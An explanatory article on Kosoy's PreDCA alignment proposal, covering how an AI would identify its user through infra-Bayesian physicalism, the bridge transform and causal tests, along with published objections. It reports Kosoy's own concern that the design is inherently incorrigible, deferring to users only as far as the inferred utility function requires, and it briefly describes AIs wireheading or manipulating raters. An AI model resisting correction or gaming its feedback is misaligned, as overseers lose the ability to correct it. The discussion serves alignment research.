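# Objections to how PreDCA identifies the user and the user's values

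## How PreDCA defines the user and the user's values

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) is a proposal for an artificial intelligence that works out who its user is and what that person values, then acts on those values. Vanessa Kosoy, who researches AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend), published it in 2022. Kosoy defines the user as an agent who could have prevented the AI from existing, and the user's values as the goal that best explains the program the user's mind runs. Both definitions rest on infra-Bayesian physicalism, a mathematical theory she developed with Alexander Appel, but the proposal itself is still an informal sketch. Readers on the forums where PreDCA appeared have raised objections, and some of the most serious come from Kosoy herself.

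### An AI without a feedback channel

In most methods for teaching an AI what people want, people give rewards, ratings or instructions, and the system learns to act so that this signal comes out well. The signal can come out well without people getting what they care about. A capable system might raise its reward by overwriting the memory that stores it, which alignment researchers call wireheading. Or it might manipulate the people who give the ratings until they approve of whatever it does.

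PreDCA's designers give the AI a definition of "the user" and a definition of "what the user values", and the AI has to find out who and what fits them, much as it would find out the mass of the Moon. There is no channel through which people rate the AI or tell it what to want. Faking a sensor reading would gain the AI nothing, because the reading is only evidence about a fact, and faking it doesn't change the fact. Kosoy considers pointing at a person who already has human values more tractable than writing those values down directly as a formula.

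Pointing an AI at a person is also hard, for reasons Kosoy (2023) describes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Watching a person shows what she did, but not what she would have done in situations that never came up. It is also unclear where the person ends. Her outputs might be her muscle contractions or the voltages at the surface of her cortex, and they may or may not include her inner monologue. Even if engineers settled this and wired sensors to her muscles, the AI's pointer might be to the sensors rather than the muscles, which would again leave it pointing at a channel. Kosoy proposes treating the person as a program and having the AI look for that program in its model of the world.

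Suppose Alice types the command that starts the AI while Bob works in the next room. A cat has been sitting beside the power cable and could have bitten through it. A human visitor would immediately see that the AI is there to serve Alice. The AI has to reach the same conclusion from a description of physical states and computations that doesn't label anyone as the user. It also has to take seriously the possibility that Alice, Bob and their surroundings are part of a simulation that some other agent runs for its own purposes.

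### Hypotheses about physics and about programs

The standard mathematical model of an ideal agent separates the agent from its environment. The agent sends out actions and receives observations, and each of its hypotheses is a rule for predicting those observations. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, a podcast interview from April 2022, Kosoy explained to Filan what goes wrong with this model. To predict what a camera will show, a physical theory needs a long, complicated addition that translates quantum fields into pixels. Some absurd hypotheses are also simple for such an agent. When somebody throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, and "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is a short addition to a theory written in pixels. It would be a very complicated addition to a theory written in particles.

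A more important defect for PreDCA is that hypotheses of this kind cannot include events before the agent's first observation, so the agent cannot represent the question of who switched it on.

Hypotheses in infra-Bayesian physicalism take what Kosoy calls a bird's-eye view, describing the whole universe without giving the AI a special position in it. The AI knows its own source code and looks for the places in the described universe where that code runs. If the hypothesis is true, the AI should expect to see the inputs that the code receives there.

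Each hypothesis, written Θ, covers both the state of the physical world and what programs return when they run. Φ is the set of possible states of the physical universe, each a complete description. Γ is the set of all ways of assigning an output to every program, so in one element of Γ the program that adds 2 and 2 returns 4, and in another it returns 5. Γ includes wrong outputs because an AI with limited computing time does not know what most programs return, and because the later steps of PreDCA depend on asking how the world would look if some program had returned something else.

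Θ is a *joint* belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical world, in symbols Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ), where □ marks an infra-Bayesian belief. It matters that the belief is joint, because an operation called the bridge transform uses the links between outputs and physical states to recover which programs the universe runs. For example, let A be the program that takes everything Alice has seen and felt so far and returns what she does next. Θ links the output "press Enter" to physical states in which the AI starts, and "go to lunch" to states in which the screen stays dark.

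Φ can differ between hypotheses, since one may describe the world in atoms and another in quantum fields, but Γ is the same for all of them. Kosoy and Appel therefore let values refer to computations, that is, to which programs run and what they return, so the AI does not have to translate Alice's values again each time its theory of physics improves.

The infra-Bayesian part of the name concerns uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a single probability to each event. An agent under Knightian uncertainty doesn't commit to single probabilities, so infra-Bayesian theory represents its beliefs as a set of probability distributions, any of which might be right. The agent judges each plan by its lowest expected value over the set. Suppose the AI knows only that the probability of a power cut is between 0.2 and 0.6. Plan 1 is worth 1 if the power stays on and 0 if it fails, while plan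 2 is worth 0.5 either way. The expected value of plan 1 could be as low as 0.4, so the AI picks plan 2. A Bayesian who used the middle of the range would value plan 1 at 0.6 and pick it.

To explain why an agent might need infra-Bayesian hypotheses, Kosoy and Filan discussed an agent that sees one bit a day. The bits on even days follow a rule it could learn, but it has no hypothesis that correctly describes the bits on odd days. A Bayesian agent must still assign probabilities to the odd days, perhaps by treating them as fair coin flips. If only a third of those bits are ones, all its hypotheses are false, and Kosoy argued that it may then fail to learn even the rule for the even days. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can specify the rule for the even days and leave the odd days open. Any AI that is part of the world it models always faces this problem, because it cannot hold a complete description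 of something larger than itself.

### Programs as agents

Suppose the AI now knows which programs the universe runs. Most of them are irrelevant here, such as those run by the thermostat in Alice's office or by Bob's spreadsheet, so PreDCA needs a way to tell Alice apart from them.

In this theory, an agent is a program that implements a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every possible history of actions and observations. Alice's policy therefore includes what she would do if the fire alarm rang or Bob offered her his job, as well as what she has actually done. A utility function assigns a number to each way things could turn out, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Kosoy measures how well a policy serves a given utility function by comparing it with policies drawn at random. The agency measure g is minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least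 as well as the agent's. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well as Alice's by some utility function, her g for that function is 10, using base-2 logarithms.

Humans can fit into this framework without being perfect. Alice forgets things and changes her mind, and her g is finite for every utility function, but some functions make her look far more competent than others. The one that makes her look most competent is "do exactly what Alice does", which is useless because she achieves it perfectly, just as a table perfectly achieves the goal of being that table. Kosoy's formula for inferring utility functions therefore weighs g against K(U), the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the utility function U.

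### From precursors to the user

PreDCA runs the following steps inside each hypothesis separately, so that "the user" always means the user according to that hypothesis.

PreDCA first detects the AI's precursors. Call the AI's program G. Another agent H is a precursor of G if there is a policy σ such that, had H followed σ, G's code would never have run. Alice, who started the AI, is a precursor because she could have chosen not to. Bob is one because he could have unplugged the computer first. A cat that could have stopped the AI also qualifies if its program scores high enough to count as an agent. The class is very large, and includes long-dead people whose choices led to the building of the computer and distant aliens who could have invaded the Earth in time to stop the AI. It excludes any agent the AI builds after it starts running, because that agent could not have prevented the AI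 from starting, so the AI cannot create a compliant new user for itself.

In the first version, Kosoy wanted a rough classifier that would then sort the precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. Alice and Bob are benign, and the cat is irrelevant. The malign class is for simulators. Under a simulation hypothesis, an agent elsewhere computes everything the AI observes. That agent is also a precursor, because it could have chosen not to do so, and it may stand to gain from what the AI does. To tell the classes apart, Kosoy suggested using g, the computing resources an agent seems to have, a crude model of human beings drawn from neuroscience, and whatever people know about other AIs. The AI discards any hypothesis that contains a malign precursor. Kosoy soon added a test of causal closeness to the AI, meant to distinguish Alice from Bob and the rest of humanity.

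The last step is assistance. The AI infers a utility function from the program Alice was running before the AI came into existence, and it chooses the policy that maximises that function. If Alice's later opinions counted, the AI could try to make her easier to please. With the cut-off, changing Alice does not change the AI's goal. The AI is not limited to evidence from Alice's past actions, because a program also determines responses to situations that have not yet come up. Where several humans count as users, the AI combines their utility functions. It also has to combine utility functions across hypotheses, for which Kosoy offered two methods. The first is to put the utility functions on a common scale and add them. The second is a vote among the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior probability.

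Kosoy stressed in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that these steps specify the function to optimise and leave the algorithm open. No computer could carry them out literally, because it would have to go through every hypothesis about the universe, and K(U) is uncomputable. She hopes for a feasible algorithm that approximates the specification, just as some learning algorithms come close to ideal Bayesian behaviour in small environments without tracking every possibility.

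In PreDCA, the AI's goal depends on its hypothesis about the world, so an AI with false beliefs about who started it may competently pursue somebody else's goal. For example, if it wrongly concludes that Bob typed the command, it will work for Bob. In most other designs, a false belief about the world only makes the AI worse at pursuing the goal it was given.

### The versions of 2022 and 2023

Kosoy and Appel published infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021. In 2022, Kosoy followed it with a recorded talk and a note that laid out PreDCA in a few pages. Many readers stayed away because of the mathematics, but two others wrote expositions. Tamsin Leake, who posts as "carado", turned the talk into a collection of formulas with explanations, and found the proposal very promising. Martín Soto wrote a summary for readers who knew other alignment proposals but no infra-Bayesian theory.

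On 13 November 2022, Soto followed his summary with a list of doubts. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* (Soto, 2022) argues that the proposal depends entirely on one mathematical formalisation, and that its weak points are easier to find because the plan is so concrete and every part has to work. Soto conceded that this was perhaps unfair to PreDCA. He also called it probably the most serious attempt at something like Coherent Extrapolated Volition, an older idea in which an AI would do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Kosoy replied in the comments, saying among other things that she no longer thought a model of human cognition was necessary to identify the user.

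The 2023 version reflects that change of mind. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation. Kosoy uses "superimitator" to mean an agent that takes another agent's policy and pursues the same goals significantly better. The new specification is shorter. It drops the classes of benign, malign and irrelevant precursors, and precursor detection is no longer a separate step. Within each hypothesis, the AI identifies all agents and picks out the user as the one connected to it by a tight causal loop from the AI's first moments. If it finds no user, or more than one, it discards the hypothesis. Otherwise it infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest expected utility over all remaining hypotheses. The AI now serves a single person, and Kosoy half-jokingly left the extension to groups as an exercise for the reader.

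In an optional refinement, Kosoy has the AI also infer what each possible user believes, then choose a policy by Nash bargaining. This is a game-theory rule for dividing the gains from an agreement between parties who would otherwise fall back on a default, which here is the policy from the simpler version. In the same text, she defines an AI as aligned if it approximately maximises the user's expected utility, with the expectation taken over the user's beliefs rather than the AI's. She argues that the AI would still make better decisions than the user, because it would start from the user's beliefs and then see more evidence.

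Edits to the 2023 text record a second change of names, from Physicalist Superimitation to Computational Superimitation and from infra-Bayesian physicalism to Formal Computational Realism. Most of the published objections are from 2022 and use the name PreDCA.

### Kosoy's own reservations

When she first described PreDCA, Kosoy listed her main concerns about it:

1. The definition of a precursor might contain "major conceptual holes". Informal analysis could help to find them, but she expected that only mathematical work on infra-Bayesian physicalism, and on how several agents interact within it, would give enough confidence.
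2. A good enough classifier might not be feasible. She had no concrete plan for one, since it would need knowledge from outside computer science.
3. The AI would be inherently "incorrigible". Once it is confident that it has identified its precursors correctly, it defers to the users only as far as the inferred utility function requires.

The 2023 version much reduces the second concern by dropping the classifier, though the causal test for the user then has to do what the classifier did. The third concern arises from removing the feedback channel. If the AI has wrongly identified Bob as the user, Alice can correct it only if her protest counts as evidence that changes its conclusion. Kosoy thought that good tools for inspecting the AI's reasoning would reduce the danger. She also doubted that "corrigibility", an AI's readiness to accept correction, is a clear enough concept to build on,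 and in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* she repeated her pessimism about approaches that depend on it.

The inference of values is not on the list, but she did not regard it as settled. She suspected that the utility function of an agent with finite g is somewhat ambiguous, and thought the ambiguity could probably be resolved arbitrarily or by some cautious rule. She expected that a full specification, and a check that it behaves sensibly, would take a lot more research. About a year after the underlying theory was published, she wrote that it was still her "best guess" about how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself.

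In 2023 she said she knew of no other proposal with a story for robust inner alignment, meaning protection against the learning process itself producing something with its own goals. She also called PreDCA "fairly speculative" and said that the case for a mathematical theory of agents is much more robust than the case for this one use of it. Her plan for turning it into a working system starts with an informal model, moves to a rigorous one with unrealistic assumptions, then to one with realistic assumptions, and ends with an implementation. She placed the proposal at the first stage.

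## Deciding which programs the universe runs

PreDCA looks for its user among the programs that the universe runs, and the AI gets its list of them from the bridge transform.

The test for whether the universe runs a program is whether the physical world would be different if the program had returned something else. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI checking whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The AI compares two cases, one in which it would lift its left hand on seeing a red room and one in which it would lift its right. If the physical world is the same in both cases, nothing in that world depends on what the AI would do in a red room, so the AI has no reason to expect to see one. If the two worlds differ, the universe runs the AI's program on the input "red room", which in this theory means that the AI sees a red room.

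The difference can be a matter of degree. Suppose a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if a program returns 1, and with probability 0.3 if it returns 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.4 (0.3 for "on" plus 0.1 for "off"). Kosoy and Appel proved that, for a single program with two possible outputs, this overlap is the highest probability the AI can give to the program not running. So the AI must give a probability of at least 0.6 to this program running.

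### The definition

In their 2021 article, Kosoy and Appel define the transform using triples (y, α, x). Here x is a physical state, from Φ, and y is one assignment of outputs to all programs, from Γ. The new item, α, is roughly the set of assignments that remain possible for y given all the physical facts. If every assignment in α gives program P the output 1, the physical facts settle P's output, so P counts as running. If some give P the output 0 and others 1, P does not count as running.

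A hypothesis Θ is a set of "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. The transform turns it into Br(Θ), a set of contributions over triples. A contribution θ belongs to Br(Θ) if it meets two conditions:

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y is a member of α.
2. Take any function s that replaces each assignment y with an assignment s(y). Apply it to the triples in θ, delete those in which s(y) falls outside α, and drop α from the rest. The result must belong to Θ, whichever s one takes.

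In symbols, the second condition is that pr(χ · (s × id)∗θ) ∈ Θ for every s: Γ → Γ, where (s × id)∗ is the replacing step, χ the deleting step and pr the dropping step.

The second condition requires that the hypothesis still allow the physical state when we suppose any change to the outputs of programs within α. Kosoy and Appel offer this as the intuitive reading of the definition, but say it did not originally motivate the definition. They defend the definition mostly by its mathematical properties.

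### A lamp and two programs

Suppose Bob's computer tests whether a certain 300-digit number is prime, and a lamp on his desk goes on if it is. Call this program P, and let it return 1 for "prime". Let Q be an unrelated program that nobody runs, which returns 1 if some remote digit of π is even. The AI doesn't know either output and assigns no probabilities to them. Its hypothesis only requires the lamp to match P:

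| Output of P | Output of Q | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | off |
| 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | on |

The four possible assignments are 00, 01, 10 and 11, with P's output first. Suppose the lamp is on and the true assignment is 10. Eight sets α contain 10. One is {00, 10}, which would mean that the physical world reveals Q's output and leaves P's open. Rewriting 10 as 00 gives a world where P returned 0 and the lamp is on. The hypothesis excludes that world, so this α fails. Every α that contains 00 or 01 fails for the same reason, which removes six of the eight.

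The two remaining sets are {10, 11} and {10}. P returns 1 in every member of both, so P runs in either case. With {10, 11}, Q's output is undetermined, so Q does not count as running. With {10}, Q also runs, and the hypothesis does not rule this out.

So the AI can be certain that P is running, but it cannot be certain that Q is not. Kosoy and Appel accept this because any physical description may be too coarse. A finer one might show that something in the grain of Bob's desk depends on Q. As Kosoy put it to Filan, there might be structures below the level of quantum fields that encode lots of suffering humans. (The monotonicity principle, by which running more programs can never make an outcome worse, has the same origin.)

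This result depends on the AI having assigned no probabilities to Q's output. If it had treated that output as a fair coin flip, a rewrite that sets Q to 0 everywhere would put probability 1 on an output to which the hypothesis gives only 1/2, so {10, 11} would fail and Q would count as running. Kosoy told a reader of the article that the transform degenerates in this way for ordinary Bayesian hypotheses, and more or less all programs are always running. Something similar happens when the AI already knows a result. If it asks whether the universe is running 2 + 2, she said, the answer is always yes.

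### Programs that nobody executes

Soto's critique contains a counterexample to the claim that the transform finds the programs the universe runs. One program tries to show that a theory T is consistent by searching for a model, a structure in which all of T's axioms are true. Another derives consequences from the axioms and looks for a contradiction. A theory with a model has no contradictions, so the two searches cannot both succeed.

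Without a time limit, both searches might go on forever, since some consistent theories have only infinite models, which a search through finite structures would never find. Soto therefore also gave a version with a time limit, t. Each program returns 1 if it succeeds by time t and 0 otherwise, and the AI knows that one of them will succeed by then. Exactly one program returns 1, so anyone who knows one output also knows the other.

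Suppose the universe runs only the model search. The AI checks whether the world would be different if the contradiction search had returned the other answer. Because of the link, the model search would also have returned the other answer, so the world would be different. The contradiction search therefore passes the test even though no machine runs it. Soto argued that keeping the AI ignorant of such links would not solve the problem, because the AI would then lack basic mathematics and get its model of the world wrong.

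The same effect appears in the lamp example with simpler programs. Suppose Q is now a program that returns 1 if Bob's number is composite. The AI may not know whether the number is prime, but it knows that every whole number above 1 is either prime or composite, which excludes the rows 00 and 11. When the lamp is on, only the assignment 10 is left, so α must be {10}. Q then certainly counts as running, although nothing on Bob's desk has changed and the AI has only learned some arithmetic.

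Suppose instead that Bob's computer ran the compositeness test and the lamp went on when the test returned 0. The AI would have the same two rows. Given this hypothesis, the AI could not determine by any operation which of the two programs Bob's computer runs.

A more detailed physical description would help somewhat. It could include the memory of Bob's computer, and so the intermediate results of the primality test, each of which is the output of a smaller program. If the compositeness test uses a different method, its intermediate results would remain undetermined. But the extra detail would not remove Q from the list. Kosoy and Appel proved that refining a description never makes the transform less informative about which programs run, so refinement can add programs to those that certainly run but cannot remove any.

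A program can also run without being counted as running. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether Bob's lamp displays P's output or the opposite. In a description that covers only the lamp, "on" and "off" are equally likely whatever P returns, so the AI cannot conclude that P is running. A more detailed description does fix this case, because it can include the computer's memory, which still holds the output.

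According to Soto, Kosoy had acknowledged in an earlier conversation that the transform finds the programs whose outputs the universe contains information about. This is a weaker property than being executed. Soto wanted this fixed because people care about what is actually executed. He thought the problem followed so naturally from the framework that fixing it would take a theoretical breakthrough rather than a patch. He considered such a breakthrough unlikely, but called this judgement very speculative.

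### The person in the shock room

Whether an unexecuted compositeness test counts as running hardly matters, but the theory also treats people as programs. If the AI's list of running programs can include programs that nobody executes, perhaps it can also include people who don't exist.

Kosoy answered that functional equivalence is enough. If P is an uploaded human (a person whose mind runs as software) and she knows that a different program Q is functionally equivalent to P, she considers Q an uploaded human too.

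Soto replied with a harder case. Let P be the time-limited search for a model of T. Let Q simulate a room with a human and a computer. The computer gives the human an electric shock if and only if it finds a contradiction in T, the human screams if and only if shocked, and Q returns whether the human screamed. Q's output is always the opposite of P's, so a universe that runs only P also has information about Q's output. Soto asked whether that universe contains a person in pain. He expected Kosoy to say that Q carries more information than P, and asked where the boundary lies between rearranging a program's existing information and producing new information.

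Kosoy replied that a room with a human in it, whether real or simulated, involves computing everything the human does, not just the final bit. The model search gives no information about what the human mutters while waiting for the result. In terms of the definition, α still contains assignments that differ on the muttering, so the transform does not imply that the human is there. Soto accepted this.

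The reply also gives Soto a boundary between programs that run and programs that don't. A program counts as running if the AI can derive its output from what the physical world already reveals, and one bit about a theory is far too little to derive a person's behaviour. PreDCA identifies an agent by its policy, and the theory treats the agent's response to each history as a separate computation. So a coincidence in a single output, like the one in Soto's room, cannot add a nonexistent person to the candidate users.

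The case where the AI can derive all of a person's outputs is less clear. An enormous table could list the right response to every possible history. If the AI knows that the table always agrees with the upload, then by Kosoy's principle the table is an uploaded human too. People who think that looking up answers isn't enough for a mind would call this a phantom person, and her reply about the shock room gives them no reason to change their view.

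The reply also assumes that the AI is uncertain about the human's other outputs. If a hypothesis already contained every result of the simulated room, the definition would treat the room like 2 + 2, and the human would count as existing even if nobody had run the simulation. Normally the AI would have to run the simulation to learn those results, and then there would be a person in the room. But the definition does not require the AI to have learned them that way.

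### How many copies of a program

Suppose Alice now runs the primality test on her own computer, with a second lamp. The two lamps are always on or off together, and the AI can draw the same conclusions about P as before. The transform implies that the universe runs P, and there is no further fact about how many times it does so.

In the conversation with Filan, Kosoy argued that an agent either exists or doesn't, perhaps with some probability, and that there is no such thing as the number of copies. Her example began with two servers in separate rooms running the same AI, which look like two copies. She then imagined the servers in the same room, and finally replaced them with a single computer that computes every byte twice to guard against errors from cosmic rays. At some point it becomes unclear whether there are still two copies, and she saw no general way to draw the line. A computer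 with thicker wires raises the same difficulty.

Copies of the AI count as one only if they have the same history of observations. If the universe runs the AI both on the input "red room" and on the input "green room", the two count separately. But when the AI considers which universe it might be in, it gives a universe with ten identical copies of itself no more weight than a universe with a single copy.

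Soto granted that Kosoy has valid philosophical arguments for this view. He worried that users will keep their ordinary intuitions even if she is right, and that the AI may then misread their values. Suppose Alice thinks that a thousand identical happy lives are better than one. In this theory a utility function can depend only on which programs run and what they return, so the AI cannot represent her preference. This matters little in ordinary life, because no two people have exactly the same experiences. It would matter much more in a world with uploads, where anyone could run exact duplicates.

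A researcher trained in pure mathematics, who studied infra-Bayesianism for three months with Kosoy as mentor, was uneasy about time as well as number. If only the computations matter, the AI could simulate a person's life with each moment run a thousand years after the last, on a different computer, and consider this just as good. It could even run some moments in the wrong order, although it would often have to compute the earlier ones first to get the memories right. The researcher called the idea that everything valuable is a computation defensible, but doubted that most people would accept it and did not want to build it into an AI that could take over the world.

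The same researcher thought it a good sign that the theory, which Kosoy and Appel developed for another purpose, also keeps an AI's values stable when its physics changes. But the theory is hard to check by hand. Its objects are probability distributions over sets of distributions over sets of sets of computations, and the researcher reported that "calculating even the simplest toy example was a huge struggle".

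## Finding the user among the agents that could have prevented the AI

The 2022 version of PreDCA first looks for precursors among the agents on the AI's list of running programs, then chooses the user from those precursors. Kosoy saw from the start that her definition of a precursor can miss the person who typed the command.

### When Alice was certain to start the AI

Alice is a precursor if there is a policy she could have followed under which the AI's code would never have run, and "go to lunch" looks like such a policy. A reader asked Kosoy why that would not fit her definition. Her answer depends on how the theory treats counterfactuals in which someone acts differently.

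A hypothesis is a set of contributions, whose weights may add up to less than 1, and a set that contains one contribution also contains every smaller one. To suppose that Alice goes to lunch, the AI keeps only the contributions that put all their weight on cases where her program returns "go to lunch". Take three hypotheses that agree about the computer (it starts if she presses Enter and stays off otherwise) but differ about Alice:

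| Alice's choice according to the hypothesis | Greatest total weight left after supposing that she goes to lunch |
|---|---|
| Open, with no probabilities | 1 |
| Enter with probability 0.99, lunch with probability 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Certainly Enter | 0 |

With the first hypothesis, the supposition leaves a complete description of a world in which the screen stays dark, so Alice is a precursor. With the second, dividing by 0.01 restores such a description. With the third, only the contribution that gives zero weight to everything remains, so there is no nonzero weight to divide by. Ordinary probability theory has the same trouble conditioning on an event of probability zero. In that case, the AI can't conclude either that it would have run or that it wouldn't, so it fails to detect Alice even though she started the AI.

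Kosoy tentatively called this operation a "hard counterfactual". She thinks it makes sense only when the hypothesis has Knightian uncertainty about what is being supposed, as in the first row. An agent can safely assume such uncertainty about its own future actions, but not about other people's.

Some hypotheses in the AI's prior may fix Alice's choice from the outset. The AI's existence doesn't fix it, because infra-Bayesian physicalism has no real update rule, as Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, so an observation can't settle a choice that a hypothesis leaves open. But a capable AI might come to know what Alice's program returns in the way it knows that 2 + 2 is 4, and that would also fix her choice. Kosoy did not discuss this second route, which follows from treating a decision as the output of a program.

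### Hypotheses that leave her a choice

When Kosoy raised the problem she added three considerations, and they don't all favour her definition.

The troublesome hypotheses may carry too little weight to matter. A hypothesis that fixes Alice's choice has to specify that choice on top of the laws of physics, and a simplicity prior roughly halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. If singling out Alice's program and the moment of her decision takes 100 bits, the weight falls by a factor of about 10³⁰. Nobody has estimated the actual penalty, which would be much smaller if some short general rule about programs happened to settle her choice along with many others.

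Hypotheses that leave Alice's choice completely open have a different problem. The AI judges each plan by its worst case, which under these hypotheses is always that Alice went to lunch and the AI never ran. No plan can therefore be valued above a world without the AI, and the AI has hardly any reason to prefer one plan to another. Kosoy expected such hypotheses to be "effectively falsified", so the AI would mostly ignore the hypotheses on which the definition works best.

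Kosoy's third consideration is more helpful. Alice's decision may depend on what the AI would do if she started it. Suppose she has tested the AI and will run it only if it would help her. This resembles Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a box only if it predicts that the player will not take a second box. Infra-Bayesian theory can handle this kind of dependence. For an AI with a helpful policy, the worst case is now that it runs and helps, so the hypothesis still guides its choices. Alice's decision also isn't fixed in advance, so supposing that she goes to lunch creates no contradiction, and the AI detects her.

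This works if Alice is careful about what software she runs, but it may not work if she runs whatever she receives, because then her decision does not depend on the AI's policy.

### Soft counterfactuals

Kosoy's proposed repair is to look at coarser hypotheses as well. A coarser hypothesis allows everything that the original allows, and more. If Θ makes it certain that Alice presses Enter, there may be a coarser hypothesis, not much more complex to describe, that leaves her choice open. She later turned this into a procedure, which she called a "soft counterfactual":

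1. Take the whole portion of the prior that consists of coarser versions of Θ.
2. Apply the hard counterfactual to that portion.
3. Rescale the result so that it is a proper hypothesis again.

Suppose the prior gives weight 0.01 to Θ, on which Alice certainly presses Enter, and weight 0.03 to a coarser hypothesis that only links her choice to the computer. The portion, including Θ, has a total weight of 0.04. Supposing that Alice goes to lunch removes the 0.01 from Θ and leaves 0.03, all of it on worlds with a dark screen. Dividing by 0.03 gives a hypothesis on which the AI certainly does not run, so Alice is a precursor after all.

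We can add a third hypothesis, also a coarser version of Θ with weight 0.01, under which anything may happen whatever Alice does. If we suppose that she goes to lunch, the remaining weight is now 0.04. Three quarters of it guarantees a dark screen, and one quarter guarantees nothing. The definition requires that the AI not run, and it is unclear whether a guarantee of 0.75 is enough. Kosoy had deliberately put off the question of how to treat agents that exist only with some probability.

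The numbers are invented, but the difficulty they illustrate could be serious. A simplicity prior favours short hypotheses, and very vague hypotheses are short, so they might well outweigh the useful one. Kosoy's original condition, that the coarser hypotheses not be much more complex than Θ, does not exclude them. A workable soft counterfactual probably needs a second condition that keeps the links between people and machines but leaves the people's choices open.

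### Applying the bridge transform twice

In a later comment, Kosoy proposed a definition of causal influence between programs that she thought was even more elegant. It applies the bridge transform a second time, with facts about one chosen group of programs in place of the physical world.

The AI starts from Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ) and computes its bridge transform. It then chooses a set of programs Q and keeps only the outputs of all programs and the facts about which outputs in Q the world settles. The result belongs to □(Γ × 2^Δ), where Δ is the set of possible assignments of outputs to the programs in Q and 2^Δ is the set of subsets of Δ. This has the same form as Θ, so the AI can apply the transform again to identify the programs that affect whether those in Q run.

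To find its precursors, the AI lets Q contain its own program. If Alice's program returns "press Enter", the physical facts determine what the AI's program returns, which means the AI's program runs. If Alice's program returns "go to lunch", the physical facts don't determine what the AI's program returns. The facts about the AI therefore depend on Alice's output, and the second transform identifies her. As a check, Kosoy noted that if Q contains all programs, the procedure returns the programs that are running. There are two natural ways to narrow the first result down to Q, and she wasn't sure which was correct.

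When Θ is certain about Alice, this definition doesn't break down, but it has a different fault that her comment doesn't mention. The bridge transform treats any program with a known output as running, as it does with 2 + 2. In the second application, "running" means "affecting the AI", so every program with a known output would count as affecting the AI. That would include Alice, but also 2 + 2 and any stranger whose behaviour Θ happens to fix. The programs in Soto's counterexample would be a problem here too, because a program whose output is mathematically tied to Alice's decision would pass the test along with hers. Unlike the hard counterfactual, which misses a real precursor, the double transform can admit false ones that the next step of PreDCA would have to remove.

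Kosoy relies on this kind of causality again in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. She describes it there as the results of some computations controlling whether other computations run, or on what input. Alice's action in one situation can thus affect what Bob observes in another. Kosoy says the theory seems to have this notion, but she does not define it.

### Agents that the AI creates, and repeated runs

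An agent that the AI builds later could not have prevented the AI from starting. Kosoy gave a further reason why such an agent can't become the user. When the AI works out which programs run, it doesn't assume that it will follow any particular policy. Suppose it would build an assistant called Carol under some policies but not others. Then the physical facts don't determine what Carol's program returns, so Carol isn't on the list of running programs and the AI never checks whether she is a precursor.

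The definition is harder to apply when the same AI runs more than once. Suppose Bob tests the system on Monday while Alice is abroad, and Alice starts it for good on Tuesday. If she had gone to lunch instead, the AI's code would still have run, because Bob had already run it. The theory has no way to count copies of a program, so Tuesday's run isn't a second AI if both runs begin with the same inputs. Read literally, the definition makes Bob a precursor but not Alice. A natural repair would be to ask whether the AI would have run on the inputs it received on Tuesday, since a program on a new input is a separate computation in the theory. Both the problem and the repair are inferences from Kosoy's wording, which doesn't cover repeated runs.

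### Distance from the AI

Even a perfect definition of a precursor would cover far too many agents. Kosoy said the human precursors would include everyone who ever lived "and maybe some hominids".

The first version of PreDCA would have used a rough model of human beings to sort the agents that could have prevented the AI. Soto pointed out that such a model could only describe computational properties of human thinking. "Has two legs" is a physical property, and the AI could apply it only if engineers first solved the problem of finding legs in every possible theory of physics. He added that a physical criterion would be another imperfect stand-in for what the designers meant, and a powerful system might satisfy it in an unintended way. Kosoy's causal test avoids both difficulties because it ignores what an agent is made of and measures how closely the agent's actions and observations connect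 with the AI's.

The test determines which moments in one agent's life can influence which moments in another's. The AI imagines taking a random action at some moment and checks how much information about that action reaches the other agent's observations. This lets it define two "causal cones", analogous to the light cones of physics. One contains everything the AI can influence from its origin onwards. The other contains everything that can influence the AI up to a time t after its origin. An agent in both cones has been influenced by the AI and has influenced it in return by time t.

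Suppose Alice reads the screen and types an answer within 2 seconds, while Bob needs a minute to hear the noise through the wall and come in. Aliens four light years away would need at least eight years to reply. Alice's great-grandmother never enters the first cone, because nothing the AI does can reach her. To a first approximation, the user is the precursor who is in both cones at the smallest t, so in this case the user is Alice.

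Kosoy measures the degree of influence by mutual information, the number of bits by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose the AI displays one of eight symbols at random, so there are 3 bits of uncertainty about which one it displays. Alice reads the symbol, which removes all the uncertainty, so the mutual information between the AI's action and her observation is 3 bits. Bob hears one click through the wall for four of the symbols and two clicks for the other four. That leaves him with four possibilities, or 2 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information for him is 1 bit. The cat sees the same flash whichever symbol appears, so the mutual information for it is 0.

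Kosoy noticed that information passes less completely from the user to the AI than from the AI to the user. Alice can see every symbol that the AI displays, so her observations should have nearly the highest possible mutual information with its actions. The AI's sensors can't realistically measure every nerve signal that leaves her brain. If she chooses at random among 16 gestures and the camera can only sort them into four groups of four, the AI receives 2 of the 4 bits in her choice. The total number of bits also depends on where one draws the boundary around Alice.

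She therefore suggested fixing t at a value where only the user should be in both cones, and choosing the agent that remains in both when the AI demands the most mutual information. If the AI demands the same amount in both directions, an agent's score is the lower of its two figures. Alice has 3 bits in one direction and 2 in the other, so she scores 2. Bob would score at most 1 even if the AI could observe him perfectly. The rule also excludes somebody who watches the AI's screen over a remote link without sending anything back, and a cleaner who walks past the camera but can't see the screen.

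### Who is in the room

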